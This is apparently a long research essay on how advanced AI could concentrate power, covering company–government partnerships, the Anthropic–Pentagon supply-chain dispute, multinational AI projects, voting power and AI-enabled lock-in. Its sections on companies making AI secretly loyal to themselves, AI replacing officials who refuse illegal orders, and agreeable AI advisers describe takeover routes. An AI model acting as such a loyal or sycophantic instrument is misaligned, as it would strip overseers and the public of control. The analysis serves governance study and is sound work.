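| End of the slowdown | lift limits once outsiders confirm the safeguards work | leave the timing to the members |

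The row on the leader's costs is probably the most informative. A leading company gains from a rule that stops others from catching up, so its support for such a rule is weak evidence. Delaying a finished model that it could have sold is much stronger evidence, especially if its rivals have not yet promised to do the same. OpenAI did something close to this when it paused training in July and halted the release of a new model the day before the White House meeting. But it was under intense scrutiny after the July breach, and releasing another unsafe model might have hurt it more than the delay did.

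Prices and safety budgets would also help show whether the agreement was sincere. If the companies stopped racing and saved money on computing power, a sincere agreement should lead them to spend more of that money on safety or compete harder on price for their existing models. If prices rose while safety budgets stayed flat, the subscribers' account would look much stronger.

So far there is little of this evidence either way, because no slowdown has taken effect. The suit relies heavily on public statements, and saying publicly that everyone should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. Private messages would be more revealing. Musk's suit made the founders' 2017 emails public, and the subscribers' suit could do the same for what the companies' leaders wrote to one another around 12 September, if it reaches document discovery. Messages about how to test a dangerous model would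 support the companies, while messages about profit margins or which competitors could not afford the audits would support the subscribers.

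## When a government and an AI company act together

An AI company that tried to dominate everyone else would first have to overcome its own government. This is the main reason Torges puts the routes that involve only company leaders at only about 8%. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought also considers a private company less likely to rule the world than a government project or an international one, because the company's government starts with far more hard power.

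A democratic head of government faces judges, legislators, officials and soldiers who can refuse to go along, and private companies that own the best AI. Torges observes that an autocrat faces few such checks and could fairly easily take direct control of AI systems in their own country.

A president and the chief executive of an AI company could each remove the other's main obstacle. The president could stop government agencies from interfering with the company, and the company could supply AI to replace people who refuse illegal orders. This helps explain why Torges ranks a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading company as one of the two largest routes. Only a handful of people would be partners, so most officials and company staff would be outsiders, and some could still resist.

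### Whether a company would need a partner

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a government could lose its advantage over a company. Governments will increasingly need AI to defend against AI, by finding software flaws before attackers do, spotting fraud that is too fast for human auditors, and stopping armed drones. At present the leading companies' models are only a few months apart in capability, so no government has to depend on one supplier.

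An intelligence explosion could change that. If the leading company is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster, its lead becomes equivalent to 30 months of progress at the old pace. Its rivals' systems may then be useless against its own. Cotra imagines a scenario in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, is a threat to people and they have to rely on Claude itself for protection.

The company could then make its AI secretly loyal to itself and sell it to the government, whose army and police would depend on it. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

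Torges and Cotra differ mainly about timing. A government can stop a company if it acts while police can still walk into a data centre and switch it off. In Cotra's scenario, the company gets too far ahead before the government acts. Cotra gives no figure for this, and says it depends on how quickly AI improves once it is doing the research.

One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level, but a closer race would leave them less time for safety. Cotra prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. A third party would have to check that companies follow both rules. If the head of government were the company's partner, the third party would need to be someone the head of government could not dismiss.

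In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch suggests that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely. The executive branch would then have a lot of control over the goals of AI systems and over which models companies could release.

### What each side can offer, threaten and withhold

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can strengthen each other, so they shouldn't be treated simply as opponents. The table is based mostly on the paper's list of methods.

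| | Government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Can offer | Subsidies, chips, electricity, protection from antitrust law | Surveillance, weapons, cyber tools, economic growth |
| Can threaten | Fines, export controls, a forced break-up | Moving abroad, lobbying for rules that weaken the state |
| Can withhold | Contracts, access to the power grid | Its newest models and the details of how they work |

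A threat by the largest developers to move abroad would probably be weak, because they cannot take their data centres with them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the government and the leading companies as co-dependent. The government needs the companies to preserve its strategic edge and a rising stock market, and the companies will accept a great deal of government control to keep competing.

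The balance between the government and the company depends on what each could do without the other. Suppose they can gain 100 units by cooperating and split them according to Nash's bargaining solution, so that each gets its outside option (what it could gain without the other) plus half of what is left. The outside options here are invented.

| Situation | Outside options (government, company) | Shares (government, company) |
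|---|---|---|
| Several companies have equally good models | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |
| The state depends on one company's models | 0, 40 | 30, 70 |
| The state has taken over the models and can run them | 80, 0 | 90, 10 |

The government has a reason to take control before it becomes dependent on the company, and the company has a reason to make itself indispensable before the government does so. Each also has reason to doubt the other's promises. A president may promise the company's leaders a lasting share of power in return for their models, but would have little reason to keep that promise once the state could run the models itself. The company may promise never to alter the models the army relies on, but the army may be unable to check whether it has altered them.

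A copy of today's model would not make the state independent of the company for long, because the model would soon be out of date and the state would still need the company's researchers to build the next one. The researchers would lose this bargaining power if the AI could train its own successor.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It later wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the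 government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could have taken the much milder step of letting its contract with the company lapse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's measures and calls the record it produced to justify them "slim".

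Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
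| Position in early December | The ruling is in effect | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The Washington majority said it did not dispute her conclusions, but that the law before it depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had admitted building restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

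Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Her argument bears on Cotra's fear of double agents, because a company that openly refuses two uses is behaving differently from one that hides a loyalty in its model. But a customer who cannot inspect the model may treat both companies the same way.

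The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

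The Pentagon's supporters argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's problem is real, since a commander cannot plan an operation around a system that may refuse an order partway through. But that problem does not explain why contractors had to stop dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

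Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They wrote that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also wrote that developers will avoid building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. According to the officials, the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, which would mean the government was punishing a supplier it still wanted.

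Cotra's rule that AI should obey the law would not have settled this dispute. A model trained only to follow the law would carry out any lawful surveillance, so Anthropic's two limits would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacted them. The rule would still help against a president who gave illegal orders.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power through AI. It shows that a company can refuse a government and challenge the punishment in court. But a refusal protects the public only while the government cannot get an equally good model from a more willing supplier. A president looking for a partner would also avoid the companies most likely to refuse. The courts were also slow compared with AI. Nearly seven months passed between the formal designation and the September ruling. If research ran ten times faster, almost six years of progress at the old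 pace would fit into that time.

Other technology leaders have moved closer to the Pentagon. On 30 September, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend future military technologies. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. In November a federal judge called the project's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered everyone involved to preserve their records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The project only advises, but outsiders would find a partnership forming in a closed committee much harder to notice than a dispute in open court.

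### The East India Company

Britain's East India Company combined business and government for much longer than any AI company has existed. Singh and Reuel note that by the 19th century it had a private army and a governing structure, and collected taxes. The British state profited from the company's conquests, and the company depended on Parliament to renew its charter.

Parliament took this power back in stages. It began regulating the company in 1773, set up a government board to supervise it in 1784, and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

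Britain could be slow to take over from the East India Company because it always had the stronger navy and the company could not outgrow it in a few months, as an AI company might. The takeover did little for Indians, who had no more say in how they were governed under the Crown than they had under the company. When a state takes over from a company, outsiders gain only if the state is accountable to them.

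### Whether the state should take control of AI

Leicht thinks *securitisation*, which means treating AI as a matter of national security and bringing it under state control, is inevitable. Officials will ask whether thieves could steal a model or users could remove its safeguards, and companies can answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy any intelligence official. Governments failed to keep control of encryption because software is easy to copy, but advanced AI needs large data centres and chips that a state can control. The state could also use the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and models, so its control might last.

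Leicht does not want intelligence agencies or political appointees to have all this power, and proposes dividing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties.

David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March, sees state control itself as the danger. On a podcast in November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve every frontier model, whose officials would use this power to suppress opinions they disliked. He expects this to end in "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

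Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and the Democratic proposals it lists concern safety tests, liability and shutdowns, not opinions. But officials of either party who can block a model for one reason may later block one for other reasons. On 12 June, Trump's Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

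Two American proposals would divide power differently between the government and AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order companies to restrict or shut down AI products. A bipartisan bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block models it considers unsafe, but companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Senate bill comes closer to what Leicht wants, though a company that won its challenge after seven months might by then have an obsolete model.

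Dividing power among agencies does little if one president can dismiss all their heads. Third parties would need their own access to the models and a right to publish what they find. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September provides neither. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord gives no public authority the right to receive reports.

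Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in September that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He suggested that several elected governments might oversee AI jointly, though he thought this would take years to arrange (quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). Amodei has an interest in joint oversight, because it would leave Anthropic less exposed to the government it is suing.

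## When states pool their AI

Amodei's idea of several elected governments controlling a technology together has one close precedent. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly merged their countries' work on the atomic bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, the two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would share out scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

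The partnership worked while the war lasted. Britain sent its scientists to America, and in July 1945 it formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. That November, after Harry Truman and Clement Attlee had taken office, the United States, Britain and Canada said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy", in the words of a memorandum quoted in US State Department records.

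Less than nine months later, Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. Attlee had warned him that the bill would shut out Britain too, according to the extract from Truman's memoirs in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*.

### Why the promise failed

By 1946 the United States no longer needed Britain. The two countries had worked together to get the bomb sooner. The Americans had paid far more, and they now had the bomb and the factories that made it. Britain's main remaining asset was its claim to half of the uranium the partners bought jointly.

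The wording also favoured the Americans. It promised a full exchange of scientific research, but only as much information about building and running large plants as would help to finish the project quickly. The project was now finished, and what Britain wanted most was information about the plants. The November promise was no clearer. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that the Combined Policy Committee had been discussing what "full and effective cooperation" meant, and that Attlee was urging Canada to take a strong position. The committee was supposed to settle such questions, but it answered to the same governments that disagreed about them.

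When Congress passed the McMahon Act, Roosevelt was dead, Churchill was out of office, and legislators did not know about the Quebec Agreement the two men had signed. A president's promises to a coalition of states last only if later presidents and legislatures are willing to honour them.

Britain could protest but had few ways to punish the Americans. According to another memorandum in the US State Department's files, by 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins was suggesting that Washington promise full cooperation "subject to the limitations of existing legislation". In January 1948, less than five years after gaining its veto, Britain gave up the right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, along with much of its uranium, in return for limited technical information.

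### How Britain got back in

Attlee's government decided in 1947 to build its own atomic bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on the American one. Talks about restoring cooperation with the United States collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its bomb in 1952.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans fear they were falling behind. In November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The following summer Congress allowed the government to share nuclear weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. The United States and Britain then signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials and information.

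It is hard to say how much Sputnik and Britain's successful test each contributed. President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for the change on 25 October, three weeks after Sputnik but two weeks before the British test, so fear of the Soviet Union probably started the process. But Congress's condition meant that only an ally with a serious weapons programme could benefit. In bargaining terms, Britain had raised its outside option, and the United States had a new reason to want a partner.

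Britain needed 12 years to recover what it had lost. It could do so because its scientists had taken their knowledge home and the technology was changing fairly slowly. A state that contributed only money or electricity to a joint AI project would leave with much less knowledge. If AI were improving its own successors, a partner that lost access for even one year might never catch up.

### How often allies keep their word

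*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that when wars broke out between 1816 and 1944, states did what their alliance treaties required about 75% of the time. An earlier study had put the figure at only 27%, but it counted only whether allies fought on the same side. Leeds and her colleagues read each treaty to see whether it required fighting or something less, such as staying neutral, and excluded wars to which its terms did not apply.

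In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used newer data, extended the period to 2003, and found that states had kept their commitments only about half the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards, so the later years account for most of the difference between the two studies. Revisions to the data probably explain the rest.

The 22% figure may understate how reliable modern alliances are, because it leaves out alliances that prevent wars. If attackers avoid countries with dependable allies, the alliances tested in war will mostly be the doubtful ones. These studies also concern promises about war, while members of an AI project would be promising to share technology, so the figures are at best a rough guide.

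Even so, a joint project should not depend on every member keeping its word. If five members each keep their word 75% of the time, independently, all five will do so only 24% of the time. If each keeps its word 50% of the time, the figure falls to 3%.

In a 2003 follow-up study, Leeds found that states were more likely to break their promises if their power or political system had changed since they signed. Major powers broke them more often, and democracies less often. The McMahon Act fits the first two findings but not the third, because a democratic legislature broke the promise by passing a popular law. AI could shift power between members quickly, so the member with the best models would probably be the most tempted to break its promises.

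### The American cut-off in June 2026

The Commerce Department's order restricting two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also shut out America's allies. It applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to one of the models, Mythos, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

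Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", mainly large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An Axios report carried in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) says the department lifted the controls on 30 June but can restore them whenever it sees fit. The Business Standard column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* says instead that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved partners.

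The 2026 order was a much smaller breach than the McMahon Act, because the EU was a prospective customer rather than a co-owner and the order lasted 18 days instead of 12 years. But it required only a letter from one cabinet member, while cutting off Britain in 1946 required an act of Congress.

The allies did not retaliate. Days before the controls ended, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure the minerals and other supplies that AI needs. But they are also looking for alternatives. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes a proposed EU law meant to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to strategically important AI. An ally with its own model would have less to lose from another such letter, as Britain had less to lose once it had its own bomb.

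### Proposals for sharing advanced AI

Proposals for international AI projects mostly explain why states should join. They give less detail on how members would make decisions or what would happen if one left.

The most centralised proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), describes a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Any state could join, and members would share benefits such as new medicines, but only a few vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Most members would therefore have to trust the facility's staff. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which would at least avoid giving the strongest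 member physical control.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws lessons from the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American share started at 61%. Allies accepted this because they got a working system much sooner than they could have built one. The American share later fell as other countries made more use of the satellites. The United States had a lasting reason to share because a satellite network is useful only if other countries connect to it, but a country with a decisive lead in AI might have no such reason.

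In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers" build a leading model together, without the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little of either to compete alone. Such a group would seek independence more than dominance. They report that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They estimate that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, so few bridge powers could afford to keep up alone.

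The bridge powers would still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The United States already uses that dependence to influence other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An ally whose data centre runs on American chips therefore cannot freely choose its customers. Washington could use similar rules against a rival project, though it has not said it would.

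The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a coalition that would prevent superintelligence, not share it. The United States and China would probably lead it. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. That could be a problem for an agreement that might have to last for decades. Everyone could see that Hitler had been defeated, but if the agreement worked and no dangerous system appeared, governments might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

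Amodei's suggestion is the least developed. In the September interview, he said he would be willing to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", then retreated from handing it over and spoke of oversight or joint governance (full exchange in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Oversight would leave the models with the companies, but joint governance might not, so the two could give governments very different amounts of power.

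| Proposal | Members | Votes | Control of the models | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | No rule | One central facility | No rule, but outsiders lose access to chips |
| Intelsat-style project | The United States and allies at first | In proportion to investment, as in Intelsat | A jointly owned organisation | Intelsat's members could withdraw |
| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers | Founders decide, with an emphasis on speed | Founders decide; licensing to members is the working assumption | No rule |
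| MIRI's coalition | Led by the United States and China | No rule in the essay | Nobody may build superintelligence | Ends once the world can proceed safely |
| Amodei's remarks | Elected governments | No rule | Undecided between oversight and joint governance | No rule |

The rules on what a departing member can take may matter most. If it can take a copy of the model, any member can leave with the coalition's most powerful weapon. If it must leave with nothing, the member hosting the model can treat the others badly, because leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt the host. One compromise would be to let a departing member keep using the current model under monitoring but give it no share in the next one. The host would still have to keep providing the service.

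### Why votes are not the same as power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose members A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a decision needs 51. A can win with B or with C, but B and C together have only 50 and cannot win without A.

The *Banzhaf index* measures this by listing every combination of members that can win and counting how often each member is critical, meaning that the others would lose without it. When A votes with only B or only C, both members are critical. When all three vote together, only A is critical, because A needs just one of the others to win. A is therefore critical three times, and B and C once each, which gives A 60% of the power and the others 20% each. B's ten extra votes make no difference. A also has a veto, since nothing can pass without it.

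Moving one vote can change the result completely.

| Votes of A, B and C | Who can pass a decision | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 31, 20 | Any two members | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 50, 30, 20 | A with either of the others | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 51, 29, 20 | A alone | 100%, 0%, 0% |

States negotiating over an AI project should therefore pay at least as much attention to how many votes a decision needs as to how many votes each state gets. With the 50/30/20 split, requiring 81 votes would give every member a veto and a third of the power, but would also cause more deadlock. Intelsat used a milder version of this rule. With 61% of the votes, the United States would have controlled everything under simple majority voting, but important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points more. The United States could block anything but always needed partners to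 get its way.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real allies tend to vote with the same partners repeatedly. It also counts only power that comes from voting. If the three countries on the Combined Policy Committee had each voted as a bloc, with four of its six seats needed for a decision, the United States would have had 60% of the power by this index, and Britain and Canada 20% each. Britain and Canada lost their access despite their votes, because the committee's decisions did not bind Congress. An AI project that required approval keys from several governments for orders to the AI would have the same weakness if one government could seize the data centre.

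### Whether a coalition of democracies would prevent abuse

Supporters of joint control can point out that abuse would be harder to hide from several governments than from one. A president who had intimidated the courts at home would still have to deal with foreign parliaments and judges. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group whose members have different interests would also find it harder to withhold its AI from everyone else than a single state would, because a single state faces little internal resistance to keeping the technology to itself.

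If five partner governments each have a 30% chance of publicly objecting to an abuse by the leading member, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 83%. But if they all rely on the leading member for intelligence and military protection, fear of losing that support could silence all five.

An objection also has little effect unless the objector can withhold something the project needs. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Such partners could seriously damage a project by refusing to supply it, but the damage would be slow. A partner that contributed only money would have less influence, much as Britain did once the Americans had their own plants. The case for joint control is therefore strongest when the members need one another and none can run the system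 alone.

The main objection is that rivals would see the pool as a threat, even if its members saw it as a safeguard. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an American bid for dominance through AI could push China into a race it does not yet seem to be running. States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war between the two countries, since both have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

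They are writing about the United States acting alone, but adding its allies would probably make the project look stronger to China and no less hostile. The atomic partnership between Britain and the United States offers some evidence. The two countries kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, then their ally, but Soviet spies learned about it, partly through members of the British programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might well have wanted one whatever the two countries had done, but pooling the work gave his spies more places to look and did not persuade him that the bomb was in safe hands.

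Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Allies would reduce that danger only if they could stop an American president from using the shared AI at home. They would struggle to do that now, because most of the computing capacity is in the United States and Washington can cut off their access. A member that was a democracy when the coalition formed might also stop being one later. If that member hosted the models, its allies would have helped build AI that it could use against its own citizens, and perhaps against those allies.

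The Oxford blueprint would avoid depending on one dominant member but would leave American and Chinese AI outside its control. An American-led project would include the strongest systems, but its allies would struggle to restrain the leading state. Joint control by democracies seems likely to prevent some abuses of the members' own citizens, provided several members each hold a part of the system that the others cannot replace. It would do much less for people in China or in countries too poor to join, who would have no vote in any of the member states.

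A broader agreement might be less provocative. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. The plan, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, covers human oversight, reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would extend beyond democracies, but it would not give its members a share in anyone's models. It could divide the allies if the United States refused to let outsiders check American systems. Britain would be poorly placed to insist, because it relies on the United States for AI and nuclear cooperation.

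## When unity makes dominance last, and what keeps it open to challenge

The atomic partnership between the United States and Britain broke down soon after Roosevelt's death, but America's monopoly on the bomb lasted until the Soviet Union built its own. A dominant coalition could likewise lose a member, split, or let an outside rival catch up.

### Outside rivals

A united coalition is harder to beat, because its members can pool their chips and researchers and no rival can tempt one of them into a separate deal. Napoleon defeated several hostile alliances partly by making peace with one member at a time. But his success gave the other powers a reason to stop quarrelling. In March 1814 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. Napoleon abdicated the next month, though the allies had been winning for some time before they made that promise.

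A closely knit AI coalition could provoke a counter-alliance. Rivals might tolerate a loose group in the hope of splitting it, but a united one would give them a reason to act while they were still strong enough together to stop it. The coalition is most at risk just before it becomes dominant. After that, outsiders can win only if it makes mistakes.

Unity can make mistakes more likely by discouraging members from reporting bad news. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of noticing that a rival has found a way around the coalition's defences. If they all speak freely, there is an 83% chance that at least one gives a warning. If only one in five of those who notice speaks up, the chance falls to 27%. Members who dislike criticism could also train AI advisers to be agreeable, even though those advisers would not fear for their jobs.

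### Splits between members

Outsiders have often gained power when a ruling group split. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) used cases from Latin America and southern Europe to argue that every move towards democracy began with serious divisions inside the regime. The main division was usually between hard-liners, who wanted to go on ruling by force, and soft-liners, who thought the regime would eventually need some popular consent.

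In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with President Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. They had only a few hundred soldiers. Hundreds of thousands of civilians filled the road outside their camps, troops refused to attack the crowd, and Marcos fled within four days. The opposition candidate, Corazon Aquino, became president.

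A split between Uganda's leaders in 1971 brought worse rule. President Milton Obote had used his army commander, Idi Amin, to crush a rival in 1966 and later banned the opposition. The two men fell out, and Amin seized power while Obote was abroad. Crowds in Kampala celebrated, but Amin's regime went on to kill many people, with estimates often around 300,000.

Enrile and Ramos needed the crowd to protect them, so the opposition could expect something in return. Amin had enough of the army behind him to win without civilians. A faction with its own AI-controlled weapons would be in Amin's position. If two factions had such weapons, they could end up fighting each other, as in Sudan, where two generals who had seized power together in 2021 went to war in 2023. Outsiders would have a better chance of benefiting from a split if they controlled something that a breakaway member needed, such as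 chip supplies or one of the keys required to give the AI orders.

Unity protects a coalition from all this while it lasts. But a group that treats every disagreement as disloyalty leaves unhappy members no way to object except by plotting, so its quarrels may stay hidden until they turn violent.

### When a member dies or is replaced

Even if the group's members never quarrel, they will eventually die, retire or lose an election. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied how 961 monarchs in 42 European states fared under different rules of succession between 1000 and 1800.

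A ruler without an heir faces a coordination problem. His supporters cannot count on anyone to reward their loyalty after his death, so they start preparing for a power struggle while he is still alive. Naming an heir solves this but creates the *crown-prince problem*, because the heir now has a motive to get rid of the ruler. *Primogeniture*, under which the oldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die.

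| Who inherits | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whomever the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| The oldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs had a 63% lower risk of being overthrown under primogeniture than under election, after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The figures for overthrow include monarchs who were murdered by domestic enemies or died in civil wars.

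Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. But comparing different periods within the same state shows a similar gap of 66%, which makes that explanation less likely, although a king could still have changed the rule just as he was growing stronger. Monarchs with a parliament faced about half the risk when the comparison covered all states, but this advantage disappeared when comparing periods within the same state.

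Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that monarchs with larger families were less likely to lose their thrones. Female relatives reduced the risk of overthrow from inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced the risk from outside, presumably because they could take the throne themselves.

Primogeniture made succession orderly, but it sometimes put a child or an incompetent on the throne, and at first it seems to have made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies. It became an advantage against them only after 200 to 300 years. Of the 19 states that always used primogeniture, 10 survived to the end of the period, and a foreign power conquered only one of the other nine. All 11 states that never used it lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Outside pressure did not reliably unite elites, since monarchs in states that foreigners had often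 defeated were also more likely to fall to enemies at home.

A coalition that controls advanced AI would need a rule for who inherits a departing member's seat and approval key. Without one, the remaining members might fight over them, but a successor named too early might not want to wait, especially if better medicine kept the current member alive for another 50 years.

A disorderly succession can harm outsiders. *The perennial problem of succession* (Oxford University Press, 2022) describes how a monarch's death often led to civil or foreign war. Ordinary people suffered in those wars. But if a coalition could replace every member smoothly, outsiders would lose one of their few regular chances for change.

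### How AI could make rule permanent

Unlike a king's heir, an AI successor could keep the ruler's goals, never grow impatient to rule and never die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. They argue only that this is feasible.

They first argue that digital information can last indefinitely if machines keep copying it and correcting errors. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and a given character has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in each copy before the next check. If errors are independent and each character is restored to the version most copies share, the chance of losing that character is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further.

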